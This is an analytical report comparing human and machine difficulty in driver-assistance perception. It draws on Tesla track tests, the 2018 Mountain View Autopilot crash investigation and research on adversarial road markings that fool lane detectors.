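# Why what is hard for people may not be hard for machine perception, and what this means for safety testing

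## What makes a scene hard for a person or for a machine

Machine perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into facts about the surroundings, such as where a lane runs or what stands in it. It does not always fail where a person would expect. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, ran three Tesla cars through sharp bends without lane markings while the driver ignored every alert, and the cars came to a safe stop in all 30 runs. When the same cars drifted off a straight road, they gave neither a warning nor a steering correction in half of the cases.

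The two researchers attributed the surprise to a common misconception that what people perceive as hard in driving is also hard for an automated system. They guessed that the bends may have been easier to detect than the road edge, or that engineers spend less effort on problems that look easy. Testing either guess first requires defining "hard", which can refer to several quantities that are not necessarily correlated.

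### Three meanings of difficulty

A scenario is a defined driving situation or test item that a system runs through one or more times. Judged human difficulty is how hard the scenario looks to an observer. Measured human difficulty is how often people make errors when they attempt it, or how long they take. Machine difficulty is how often a given version of a system fails it over repeated runs.

People mostly judge a scene to be harder when more is going on in it. In the simulator study *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), 29 drivers found it more complicated to drive safely in the two more complex environments than in the simplest one. Participants in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) thought a simulated self-driving car was less safe when the scenario included obstacles.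 Experts' opinions can also decide what gets tested. For *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2020), researchers asked experts which attributes make a scenario complex for an automated vehicle, turned the answers into weights, and scored 67,455 recorded highway scenarios. Only 8 scored as highly complex. A tester who kept only those 8 would discard more than 99.9% of the recorded scenarios based on experts' opinions.

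Much of the research on what makes scenes hard for people concerns visual clutter, whose measured effect varies between studies. Rosenholtz and colleagues, quoted in *Predicting human complexity perception of real-world scenes*, define clutter as an excess or disorder of items that makes someone worse at some task. *Active visual search in naturalistic environments reflects individual differences* found that people located targets faster and more accurately in less cluttered scenes, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 between clutter and reaction time. In *Stage-Specific Effects of Spatial Organization on Visual Search Under Clutter*, clutter slowed the search but accuracy stayed fairly stable, so the effect on difficulty depends on whether it is measured by time or errors. *Assessing visual search performance using a novel dynamic naturalistic scene* found no significant effect of clutter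 in a moving virtual-reality scene, although crowd density did have a significant effect.

Judged difficulty is also a weak guide to where people crash. *The Context of Crash Occurrence* (Wang, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) compared complexity ratings of road scenes, from online workers and from the language model GPT-4o, with five years of crash records from Massachusetts. A statistical model given the contents of the image, the car's speed and the type of road assigned scenes to the correct one of three crash-density levels 88.0% of the time. Adding GPT-4o's rating gave 87.4%, and adding features that a network had learned while predicting the workers' ratings gave 86.6%. Features learned from GPT-4o's ratings did help, raising accuracy to 90.2%. The ratings themselves seem to have added little information about crashes beyond a plain description of the road. However, crash density counts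 crashes per area, so a busy road scores high partly because many cars use it.

How hard a scene is for a machine also depends on the particular system. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, took this into account when they defined "scene drivability" as how easy a scene is for an automated car to navigate. They trained a network to predict steering angle and speed from video, compared its output with what the human driver had done, and marked a scene as hazardous if the two differed by more than a set amount. They then trained a second network to predict such failures up to two seconds ahead. Although the measure counts a safe speed as a failure if it differs too much from the human driver's, it is based on the system's behaviour rather than the scene's appearance.

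Almost by definition, people judge a cluttered scene to be harder. Clutter makes a scene harder for a machine only when it weakens the cue, the visible feature that the system must detect to act correctly, such as a road edge, a lane line or a traffic cone. Parked cars that hide a lane line weaken the cue, but a row of shops behind the pavement may not. A scene with little clutter can also be hard for a machine, because safe driving on an empty straight road can depend on detecting one faint edge. *SortWaste* (2026), which tested object detection on a waste-sorting line, found that detection got steadily worse above a moderate level of clutter but was also poor in some uncluttered images, perhaps because the objects were broken, dirty or deformed.

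Human intuition about difficulty still has some value. Guo, Kurup and Shah (2018) wrote in *Is it Safe to Drive?*, a survey of the field, that according to accident records, automated cars fail mostly in complex or unfamiliar surroundings. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a comparison of driving software on 44 types of simulated scenario, the programs had trouble with broadly the same scenarios: accident and construction sites, junctions without signals, leaving a parking space, and giving way to emergency vehicles. Most people would probably have expected these to be hard. The programs' success rates differed on individual scenario types, but those differences deserve little weight because each type had only five routes, so a single route shifts a rate by 20 percentage points.

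*When and How Severely*, by two Nvidia researchers (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), provides the most direct evidence for a mismatch between human and machine difficulty. They tested Alpamayo R1, a model that takes in camera images and produces a planned path with a written reason for it, on 1,996 recorded clips with increasing amounts of image noise. They ranked seven kinds of scenario by complexity, from lane keeping at the bottom to intersections at the top, and measured how much noise the model tolerated before its average path error grew by 15%. Lane keeping stayed within that limit up to a noise level of 50, and intersections up to 70, the highest level tested. Their explanation is that traffic lights and crossing cars are high-contrast objects that stay visible despite the noise, while lane keeping depends on subtler cues.

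They conclude that engineers cannot use scene complexity as a proxy for risk. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. When they resampled the clips, intersections reached the top noise level in only 58% of the resamples. The 15% allowance is also relative to the error on clean images, which averaged 1.31 metres for lane keeping and 2.12 metres for intersections, so the error could grow by about 0.20 metres for lane keeping and 0.32 metres for intersections. Without added noise, the simplest scenario also had the smallest error. The experiment does support the narrower claim that, for the same model, a ranking of scenarios by complexity can differ from a ranking by tolerance to bad images.

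### From camera image to action

A car that uses a camera to stay in its lane takes several steps to turn an image into steering, and it can fail at any of them.

Detection software picks out the parts of the image that belong to lines, edges and objects. The *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes how a small model car does this. Its network finds points on the lane lines, and the software groups them, converts them to a bird's-eye view and fits a straight line to each group of 6 to 16 points or a parabola to each larger group. The network often finds too many lines, including stray ones from the opposite straight as the car leaves a hairpin, so the software keeps only the nearest line on each side of the car's centre. Choosing the wrong line puts the car in the wrong lane, even if every line detected was real.

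**Estimating position and heading.** A car needs measurements in metres and degrees to steer. Cudrano, Mentasti and colleagues (2020), in *Advances in centerline estimation for autonomous lateral control*, point out that most work on line detection only identifies the pixels that belong to a line. Their system also computes the lane's centre line, the car's heading and its sideways displacement. If *x* is the distance ahead and *y* the distance to the side, a fitted line has the form *y = ax² + bx + c*. At the car itself *x* is zero, so *c* is the sideways distance to the line, *b* gives the angle between the car and the line, and *a* describes how sharply the road bends. Small errors matter because at 35 mph (15.6 metres a second), a heading that is off by one degree carries the car about 27 centimetres sideways every second.

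The software decides whether to act by comparing the estimate with a set of rules. Tesla's *Lane Assist*, a page of the Model 3 owner's manual, lists several rules for Lane Departure Avoidance, which warns or steers when the car drifts out of its lane. The function works only between 64 and 145 km/h, on roads with clearly visible markings, and with the turn signal off. Below 64 km/h, the car could locate the line perfectly and still do nothing. A separate emergency function, for cases such as leaving the road, works from 48 km/h. Tesla's 2020 manual gave the same 64 km/h limit, and the drifts on the test track took place at about 56 km/h (35 mph). Some of the missing responses may therefore have been due to a rule rather than poor vision, although the testers had also switched on the emergency function.

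Depending on the settings, the car either warns the driver by vibrating the steering wheel or corrects its own course. A correction can come too late or be too weak, and a warning helps only if the driver reacts to it.

Not every system has these steps as separate parts. Hecker and colleagues contrast the step-by-step design with end-to-end driving, in which one network turns images directly into steering and speed. The car still has to pick up the right cue, but there may be no explicit lane estimate for an engineer to inspect when something goes wrong. Alpamayo R1's written reasons help only partly. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that when noise changed the reason, the path moved about five times as far as when the reason stayed the same, but the amount of wording that changed did not predict the size of the error.

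### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory describes the detecting step with two quantities, sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is how well a detector separates a real cue from background noise. The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the detector reports a cue or acts on it. A miss occurs when the detector fails to report a real cue, and a false alarm occurs when it reports a cue that isn't there.

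An invented example shows how the two quantities interact. Suppose a detector gives each patch of road a score. Where there is no cue, the score is normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A traffic cone adds 4 to the score, and a faint road edge adds 1. The detector reports a cue whenever the score exceeds the threshold, so we can use the normal distribution to calculate how often it reports one for each kind of patch.

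| Threshold | Cones found | Faint edges found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 50% | 16% |

At a threshold of 2, the detector looks excellent when tested with cones but misses five out of six faint edges. Lowering the threshold to 1 lets it find 50% of the edges, but raises false alarms from 2% to 16%. To find 98% of the edges, the threshold would have to drop to −1, where the detector would also report a cue on 84% of the patches that have none. Finding nearly all the edges with few false alarms requires higher sensitivity, for instance from a better camera or better training data.

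Even a 2% false-alarm rate may be too high. At that rate, a detector that made ten independent checks a second would produce about 12 false alarms a minute, and a driver would soon switch it off. A designer can require the cue to appear in several images in a row, but the warning then comes later.

A tester cannot tell what is wrong with a detector from a count of misses alone, because low sensitivity and a high threshold both produce misses. The tester also has to count false alarms to tell the two apart. Sensitivity depends as much on the detector as on the cue. An edge that is obvious to a driver, who knows where roads usually end, may produce a signal of 1 in a camera system.

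### Driver assistance and driverless systems

The danger of a missed detection depends on whether a person is also watching the road. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the car at most warns or intervenes briefly, and at Level 1 it controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but a human driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the system drives under certain conditions, and the human must take over on request. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and Level 5 has no such limits.

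Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Tesla describes its Autosteer function as adding lane detection to a cruise control that holds a set speed or following distance. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, places Waymo's driverless taxis at Level 4. Guo and colleagues explain that when a car at Level 2 or 3 encounters a scene it cannot handle, it can issue a takeover alert, which tells the driver to take control. A car at Level 4 or 5 has nobody to hand over to, so it has to slow down, stop or find another way out by itself.

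The level can also change from minute to minute within one car. On the test track, Bauchwitz and Cummings used Autopilot for the bends but only cruise control for the drifts, with the lane-departure functions in the background. The good result and the bad one therefore come from the same cars running different functions.

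## Three Tesla Model 3s on a test track, 2020

Bauchwitz and Cummings designed their experiment to test whether three cars of the same model would alert an inattentive driver consistently, both from car to car and from one run to the next. The idea that people misjudge what is hard for a machine appears only in their discussion of the results, as an interpretation of a pattern they had not set out to find.

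The two researchers worked at Duke University, and the US Department of Transportation funded the study. In March 2020 they rented three 2018 Model 3s, picked at random from a car-sharing service in North Carolina. One person drove all three, always in daylight. Each car spent one day on a public highway and one on a closed track, a two-mile loop 40 feet (12 metres) wide. Each did about ten runs of each test. Three cameras filmed the road, the driver and the car's screen. The footage shows what each car did and when, but the researchers had no record of what its software had estimated.

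### The four tests

The highway test checked how the cars keep a driver's attention. *Driver Monitoring System Reliability in an Advanced Driving-Assist System Highway Test* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020), a poster on this test, describes multi-lane highways as the setting where driver assistance runs at the highest speed and the greatest risk. The driver set Autopilot to 70 mph on a 5.2-mile stretch of interstate, took his hands off the wheel, and turned it slightly whenever the car prompted him. According to Tesla's documentation, the prompt should come about every 25 seconds at that speed, but the average for each car was between 30 and 33 seconds.

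Car 1 returned to normal automated driving after 61 of 62 requests, Car 3 after 61 of 64, and Car 2 after only 15 of 23. Car 2 swung from side to side in its lane almost as soon as the driver engaged Autopilot, and it repeatedly hit the rumble strips.

For the lane shift test, the researchers painted three lanes on a 330-foot straight and built a mock construction site at its end. Seven cones blocked the right-hand lane, and a solid yellow line directed traffic from that lane into the middle one. The old dashed lines stayed visible. The car approached on Autopilot at 25 mph, and the driver steered away only if a collision was imminent. Cars 1 and 3 avoided the cones in all ten of their runs, but Car 2 never did.

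The driver got no alert in 14 of the 30 lane shift runs. In seven of those 14, Car 1 or Car 3 steered round the cones. Bauchwitz and Cummings could not tell whether these cars were following the cones or the yellow line, so a successful run does not prove that the car recognised an obstacle. Car 3's alerts came about 10 feet later than the other two cars' alerts. The difference is statistically significant, but at 25 mph it is only about a quarter of a second.

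In the lane departure test, the driver accelerated to 35 mph on the same straight and switched on cruise control but not Autopilot. He then nudged the wheel to send the car toward the edge of the track, and waited. The researchers had switched on Tesla's emergency lane departure function and expected it to sound an alarm and steer the car back every time. They discarded two runs in which the nudge was too small to move the car out of its lane. In 14 of the remaining 28 runs, the car neither sounded an alarm nor steered. Car 1 failed to respond in 3 of 10 runs, Car 2 in 6 of 10 and Car 3 in 5 of 8.

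How often the cars steered is less certain. In the text, Bauchwitz and Cummings put steering assistance at 21% of cases and an alarm without steering at 30%, but their table of outcomes has seven runs of each, which is 25%. They also report a chi-squared value of 3.44 for differences between the cars, while the table gives 3.75, so they may have revised a count without updating every figure that depended on it. They make a larger error in the lane shift results, where they report a chi-squared value of 130, although 30 runs with two possible outcomes cannot produce a value above 30. None of these errors changes a conclusion, as the cars still differed significantly in avoiding the cones but not in responding to a drift.

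The curve test also began on the straight, at 35 mph. The driver engaged Autopilot, let go of the wheel and ignored every request to take over. The lane markings then ended, and the track turned through two sharp bends of about 120 and 190 degrees. Tesla's takeover sequence starts with a message asking the driver to apply force to the wheel. A flashing blue light follows about 10 seconds later and a red warning about 5 seconds after that, and then the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Apart from one run in which Car 2 skipped a stage, the cars followed this timing almost exactly. They stayed under control and stopped safely in all 30 runs.

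The point at which the sequence began varied much more:

| First alert, measured from the start of the first bend | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 120 feet | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| About 670 feet | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| About 1,250 feet | 1 | 5 | 4 |

In ten runs (rounded down to 30% in the text), the car therefore drove nearly a quarter of a mile, for about 24 seconds, without a lane marking or an alert. The alert sequence then lasted 15 seconds, or 770 feet at 35 mph, before the car began to stop.

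The ten latest alerts came from all three cars but occurred within 15 feet of one another, or 0.3 seconds at 35 mph. Bauchwitz and Cummings attribute the alerts to the car losing track of the lane markings. Alerts this close together may instead have had a fixed trigger, such as a particular feature of the track or an internal timer. The ordinary hands-off timer is an unlikely cause, because by Tesla's formula it should run for about 52 seconds at that speed, and the cars had been on Autopilot for only about 28.

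### Which scenario was the hard one?

In some trials, the cars did best in the most challenging scenario and worse in seemingly simpler ones. Bauchwitz and Cummings based their conclusion about human and machine difficulty on this result. They offered two explanations, that the bends offered an easier cue or that the drifts got less engineering effort, but did not test either.

In August 2022 the same two researchers published a journal article about the three cars, *Safety Implications of Variability in Autonomous Driving Assist Alerting*. They tested only Teslas because no other available cars could attempt all the scenarios, according to a passage Dan D. quotes in *Missy Cummings investigates Tesla (Aug 2022 IEEE)*, a thread on a Tesla owners' forum. The article draws the same conclusion about human and machine difficulty, but with a different example. The cars handled the construction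 zone best of the hard scenarios, and its cones may have been an easy cue to detect, at least for one version of the software.

This change matters because the 2020 report listed "responding to obstacles in the roadway" among the seemingly simpler scenarios that the cars handled worse, and the only obstacles in its track tests were the construction zone's cones. So the researchers first counted the cones as an easy task done badly and later counted the construction zone as a hard task done well. Each description fits some of the cars, since two avoided the cones every time and one never did. But if the same test can be an example of either, the finding depends heavily on how the researchers label tasks as "hard" or "simple".

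The cones are also a doubtful example of an easy cue. Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022) wrote in *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* that in many of the earlier trials the car detected and labelled a cone but did nothing to avoid it. In many other cases it did not recognise the cone at all.

Neither publication measures how hard the scenarios are for people. No group of people drove the bends for comparison, and no panel rated the scenarios, so "most challenging" is the researchers' judgement. Many readers would probably agree, but an alert driver might find the bends easy at 35 mph on an empty track about six times as wide as the car.

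The lane departure test has no obvious human counterpart. The driver made the car leave its lane by turning the wheel about four degrees on average. A function that corrects drifting must not interfere when a driver changes lanes on purpose but forgets to signal. It has to find the edge of the lane and determine whether the driver means to cross it, which a person in the passenger seat might also be unsure about.

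### Different functions and different scores

Autopilot steers continuously through a bend, so it can correct a small error a moment later. The departure function, which monitors for drift in the background, has to decide within a second or two whether to overrule the person holding the wheel. A designer might reasonably require stronger evidence before it intervenes, since a false alarm would pull the wheel against an attentive driver.

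In the bends, the edge of the track was presumably the main cue left once the markings had ended. If the cars could follow that edge for a quarter of a mile, poor detection of road edges at best partly explains the missed drifts.

The tests also differed in what counted as a failure. Bauchwitz and Cummings defined unsafe behaviour as anything that would probably have led to an accident or similar event if the driver had been distracted. In practice this became a separate rule for each test:

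| Test | What counted as unsafe | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Autopilot drove unsafely or shut itself off | 2% | 35% | 5% |
| Lane shift | The car did not avoid the cones | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Lane departure | Neither an alarm nor steering | 30% | 60% | 63% |
| Curve | The car lost control or did not stop safely | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An alert was enough to pass the lane departure test but not the lane shift test, where Car 2 was scored 100% unsafe even though it sounded an alert in three runs. If both tests had required the car to stay safe without the driver's help, the failure rate for lane departures would have risen from 50% to 75%, based on the counts in the researchers' table. If an alert had been enough in both, Car 2's failure rate in the lane shift test would have fallen to 70%.

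Scoring the cars by Tesla's own specification for alerts changes the curve test result most. Tesla's documentation, as the researchers cite it, calls for a takeover alert within 400 milliseconds of the lane markings disappearing. The cars failed to meet that standard in all 30 runs, although this was supposedly the scenario they handled best.

The scoring rule for the bends was also lenient about position. Leaving a 13-foot lane counts as a failure to keep the lane, but past the last marking the track was just 40 feet of tarmac with no lanes. The researchers measured when and where the alerts came and how bright the sky was, but not how far the cars wandered from side to side. The cars may have held a steady line, but one that strayed by several feet would have got the same score.

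Even so, a distracted driver who relied on the lane departure function under these conditions would have received no help in about half the runs. With 28 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, while zero failures in 30 runs in the bends is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The comparison between the two scenarios is weaker, though, because the gap between 0% and 50% reflects the functions and the scoring rules as well as the difficulty of the scenes.

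### Was the emergency function meant to work at 35 mph?

The researchers' appendix lists both of Tesla's lane departure functions, the ordinary one and the emergency one, as switched on. When Tesla announced the functions in 2019, it said the ordinary one worked from 25 mph, according to the text carried by Electrek, an electric car news site. By April 2020 Tesla had raised that minimum to 40 mph (64 km/h). Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual* (2020) for North American software version 2020.44, which is later than the tests, also gives a minimum of 40 mph for the emergency function.

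If both functions had a 40 mph minimum in March 2020, the researchers were testing them outside their specification, and the cars should not have responded in any run. They sounded an alarm in 14 of the 28. Every run was at 35 mph, so a strict speed threshold should have given the same result each time, unless it was so close to 35 mph that tiny variations in speed made the difference. A speed rule therefore does not fully explain the misses. One function may have been inactive while the other responded on its own.

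The emergency function also needs a hazard to trigger it. Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual* (2020) for software version 2020.4, which ran in at least one of the cars on the track, summarises the function as an attempt to avoid a collision with an object in an adjacent lane. The 2019 announcement also covered cars close to the edge of the road. Tesla's current manual lists three triggers: a vehicle in the next lane, an oncoming vehicle, and a car that is leaving the road in a way that may cause a collision. The track had no traffic in the other lanes, so only the last could apply, and only if the car came close to the edge.

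The markings may have mattered too. The ordinary function needs clearly visible markings, and in April 2020 Tesla also restricted it to major roads. The researchers had painted white dashes 10 feet long with 30-foot gaps, as on an American highway. It is unclear from Tesla's wording whether the software treated a test track with these dashes as a major road. Tesla could presumably check its records, but the 2020 report contains no comment from the company.

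### How gradual was the drift?

The explanation that the road edge was hard to detect depends partly on the drift being gradual, as Bauchwitz and Cummings call it. Their description of the set-up allows a check. The driver aimed just to the left of a cone that stood 130 feet ahead on the right-hand edge of the track. If *d* is the sideways distance from the car to that edge, the car's angle to the road is arctan(*d*/130), and its sideways speed is 15.6 metres a second (35 mph) multiplied by the sine of that angle. The lanes were 13 feet wide, so for a car in the middle of its lane the results are:

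| Starting lane | Distance to the edge | Angle | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost | 6.5 feet | 3° | 0.8 m/s |
| Middle | 19.5 feet | 9° | 2.3 m/s |
| Innermost | 32.5 feet | 14° | 3.8 m/s |

According to the text, the car started in the innermost lane. If that is right, and the car really headed for the cone, it swerved sharply across two other lanes. A car about 6 feet wide would have reached the first lane line about 0.3 seconds after turning toward the cone. From the outermost lane, it would have taken about 1.4 seconds to reach the edge of the lane, which fits the word "gradual" better. The caption to the track diagram puts the cone on the right-hand side but does not name the starting lane. The sentence that places the car in the innermost lane is nearly identical to one in the description of the curve test, so it may have been copied by mistake.

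The car probably moved gently, since the average nudge turned the steering wheel by only about 4 degrees. A Model 3 has a steering ratio of about 10 to 1 and a wheelbase of about 2.9 metres, so 4 degrees at the steering wheel turns the front wheels by about 0.4 degrees and puts the car on a curve of roughly 415 metres radius. Even if the driver had held the wheel there for the full 130 feet, the car would have moved only about 6 feet sideways. That is almost exactly the distance from the middle of the outermost lane to the edge of the track, and less than a fifth of the distance from the innermost lane.

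So the drift was probably gradual, but it is less clear which lane the car started in. If it started in the outermost lane, it approached the road edge, and the emergency function should have been relevant. If it started in the innermost lane, the same small nudge from the driver took it across a dashed line into an empty lane, far from any edge. In that case it may have been correct for the emergency function to stay inactive and for only the ordinary function to respond. The aim described in the text and the researchers' repeated references to the road edge suggest the outermost lane. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to record the car's position and heading when it crossed the line, which the 2020 report does not give.

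### Differences between cars and between runs

The three cars were the same model and year but differed in hardware, software and acceleration settings. Car 2 had all-wheel drive and a newer computer chip, which Tesla sold for "full self-driving". The cars ran several software versions during the tests, and the paper's text and an appendix table are inconsistent about some of them. Car 2 had received a software update the evening before testing began, and its owner said that earlier versions had also behaved oddly in the first hour or two after fast charging. The researchers had fast-charged it shortly before the highway test and about an hour before the track tests.

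Because of these differences, we cannot tell why Car 2 did so badly with the cones or on the highway. Bauchwitz and Cummings acknowledge this but argue that the variation is noteworthy whatever its cause, because certification does not account for differences between individual cars. That seems right, since a buyer of a Model 3 in 2020 could have ended up with any of these configurations.

This problem is less likely to affect the comparison between bends and drifts, because each car did all its track tests on a single day. Each car was unsafe in 0% of its bend runs and at least 30% of its drift runs. The difference could easily be due to chance for Car 1, which missed three drifts in ten runs, but that is unlikely for Cars 2 and 3.

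Differences between runs of the same car are harder to attribute to hardware. Car 2 gave its first alert in the bends after 43 feet in one run and after 1,255 feet in another. Car 1 sounded an alarm at the cones in six runs but not in four others. Light may have contributed. The sky was somewhat brighter in the five runs where Car 2 gave an early alert (an average of 178 on a scale from 0 to 255) than in the others (163). The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the researchers' camera adjusted its exposure automatically, which hid some of the variation in light. The researchers found no link between brightness and outcome in the lane departure test.

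Cummings and colleagues followed this up in the summer of 2021 with a larger experiment on three cars each of two unnamed models. Each car did 40 highway runs, half with a low sun and half with a high one. Half the runs went in each direction, so the sun was sometimes in front of the car and sometimes behind it. On the track, each car drove at 40 mph toward an inflatable dummy crossing the road, 20 times with normal lane markings and 20 times with broken, irregular ones. This design separates the effects of sun, markings, model and individual car much better than the 2020 study did. Neither study included human drivers for comparison.

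*Driver Alerting in ADAS-Equipped Cars* (Cummings and Bauchwitz, 2023) reports a highway field experiment with two car models. At least one model seemed to prompt the driver to hold the wheel more often when the sun was low and glaring. Cars of the same model again behaved inconsistently, and the two models differed widely, sometimes dangerously, in how they alerted a driver whose hands were off the wheel.

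Other researchers, at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, had found similar variation in older cars. For *Developing a Standardized Performance Evaluation of Vehicles with Automated Driving Features*, they tested seven cars from six manufacturers, including two Teslas, on a closed track. They repeated each combination of conditions three times and scored how well the car recognised the situation and reacted to it. Performance varied considerably between manufacturers, and also between repeats of the same trial with a single model.

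Two of the Virginia Tech tests resemble scenarios from the Duke study. In one, a row of barrel-shaped cones shifted the lane sideways by half or all of its width. The researchers chose this test after seeing videos of cars with driver assistance crashing into temporary barriers at construction sites. In the other, the cars followed a lead vehicle round bends with radii between 108 and 301 feet, and the radius made a significant difference to how well they followed it. Bends were therefore not uniformly easy for driver assistance, at least when it had to follow another car. Three repetitions are too few to estimate how often any one car fails, but they can reveal a car reacting differently to the same scene.

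## Lane detectors that miss real lines and follow false ones

In an earlier crash, on March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). Unlike the Duke researchers, the NTSB investigators had data from the car itself, which had logged its steering, speed and distance to the vehicle ahead about once a second.

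The software seems to have made two opposite errors within a few seconds. It probably lost track of a worn line at the edge of the car's lane, and then it followed a line that marked something else.

### The Mountain View crash

At this point the far-left lane split off as an exit to another road, and the Tesla was in the lane next to it, which continued straight. The two lanes were separated by a gore, a triangle of pavement that drivers must stay out of. It began where a solid white line split into two lines, each 8 inches wide. The gap between them widened over the next 630 feet to about 17.5 feet, where a crash cushion stood in front of the barrier.

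The car's log covers the whole approach:

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the crash cushion | Speed | Steering wheel | Vehicle detected ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 654 feet | 64 mph | 1.6° left | 84 feet away |
| 5.9 | 560 feet | 64 mph | 5.6° left | 82 feet away |
| 4.9 | 466 feet | 63 mph | 0.8° left | 80 feet away |
| 3.9 | 375 feet | 62 mph | 0.3° right | None |
| 2.9 | 284 feet | 62 mph | 1.1° right | None |
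| 1.9 | 190 feet | 65 mph | 1.0° right | None |
| 0.9 | 92 feet | 68 mph | 3.8° left | None |

Autosteer turned the wheel toward the gore 5.9 seconds before impact. Two seconds later the car was fully inside the gore. The cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it began to accelerate the car toward the 75 mph the driver had set. The car gave no warning that it was in the gore, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

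The right-hand line of the gore, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane, was worn and faded along the first half of the gore, while the left-hand line was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost its lane prediction, had identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press summary of the NTSB's account, the software picked up a "right high-confidence lane line" again about 3.5 seconds before impact and then tracked both lines of the gore.

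According to the log, the car was then about 340 feet from the crash cushion, close to where the worn stretch ended. The software may have found the line again because the paint was better there. If so, it detected the line correctly, but the car was already on the wrong side of it. For about the next two seconds, the steering wheel stayed within roughly one degree of straight, much as it would in an ordinary lane.

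Autosteer had better cues available. It can use the vehicle in front as a guide as well as the markings, and the car still detected a vehicle 82 feet ahead when Autosteer turned left. A dashcam on the other side of the highway showed that vehicle, a sedan, continuing in the proper lane. The width of the gore was another cue. If its two lines ran straight, they were about 8 feet apart when the software began to track both, while the traffic lanes there were 11.5 to 12.9 feet wide.

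NTSB investigators could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left. The sun was shining toward the forward camera, but they could not determine its effect. They concluded that limitations in the vision software had kept Autosteer from accurately staying in the correct lane.

For a person paying attention, the scene was probably easy. The investigators, who drove past four days later at about the same time of day, judged that the lines were readily visible and the glare no worse than uncomfortable. On February 27 and March 19, Autosteer had made the same error, steering left in what appeared to be the same area, and the driver had corrected it within two seconds. After the second swerve, the driver texted a friend that Autopilot had almost hit the median "again this morning". The investigators checked only 15 days of logs, so there may have been other swerves.

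People also drive into this gore without Autopilot. Eleven days before the fatal crash, the driver of a 2010 Toyota Prius entered it at night, hit the same crash cushion at more than 75 mph, and survived. The cushion was still damaged when the Tesla hit it, and the NTSB found that a working one would most likely have saved the Tesla driver's life.

The NTSB gave two probable causes: Autopilot steered into the gore because of its limitations, and the driver failed to respond, probably because of distraction by a phone game and overreliance on Autopilot. It found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver also contributed. When following another car on a divided highway, Autosteer showed its first warning only after three minutes without detecting force on the steering wheel, but this error became fatal in less than six seconds.

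The collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Tesla had designed to detect vehicles, did not react to the crash cushion either. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tested such systems only against vehicle-shaped targets and at no more than 45 mph.

### False lines made on purpose

In Mountain View, the false lane consisted of real road markings. Security researchers have since shown that a lane detector can also mistake other kinds of marks for lane lines.

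In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese security research group, tried to fool the lane detector of a Model S. Altering a real lane line made the car miss it only when the changes were conspicuous enough for a driver to notice. But three small stickers on the road were enough to make the car detect a line that wasn't there and steer toward the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time, but that is true only if the driver is watching the road.

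Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), some of them from the same laboratory, developed this into a systematic method in *Too Good to Be Safe*. They used software to search for marks that a Model S would detect as a lane line but a driver would hardly notice, then tested the marks with the real car. The car detected very unobtrusive marks as lane lines and followed them in Autosteer mode. The researchers attributed this to over-sensitivity, or in this report's terms, a low threshold.

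Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested a different system in *Dirty Road Can Attack*: OpenPilot, a driver-assistance product whose code is public. They designed patches that look like dirt on the road and tried them in 80 scenarios based on recordings of real driving. The patches pushed the car off course in at least 97.5% of the scenarios, in less than a second on average. In simulation, the resulting errors led to collisions even with automatic emergency braking switched on.

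These figures don't measure how often cars make such errors on ordinary roads, because the researchers searched for the patterns most likely to cause failure, and few roads have marks like that by chance. The experiments do show that the software's estimate of the lane can change completely when the scene looks almost unchanged to a person.

### Why finding worn lines means accepting stray marks

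Lane paint wears off, so a detector that needed a complete, bright line would be of little use on many roads. Engineers therefore train detectors on images of faded and partly hidden lines, with labels that mark where each line runs. The detectors learn to join a few pale fragments into a continuous line.

A badly worn lane line can look like pale fragments that point along the road, but so can a repaired crack, a tyre mark, the edge of a shadow or a short row of stickers. If such a mark gives the detector as much evidence as the worn line does, no threshold will let it accept the line and reject the mark. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer real lines but detects more false ones, as in the earlier example of cones and faint edges.

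People face the same problem with the fragments themselves, but they use much more of the scene. A driver can see that a supposed lane ends at a barrier, that other cars are avoiding it, or that three stickers are not road paint. People therefore find false lines easy to ignore in large part because of what they know about roads, which improves their sensitivity without better eyesight.

Software can use some of this knowledge too. If Autosteer had rejected any lane less than 11 feet wide, it would have rejected the gore until about 2.4 seconds before impact, assuming the gore's lines ran straight. That might have left time for an alarm. But the same rule would reject a real lane that roadworks had narrowed to 10 feet, where losing the lane could be just as dangerous.

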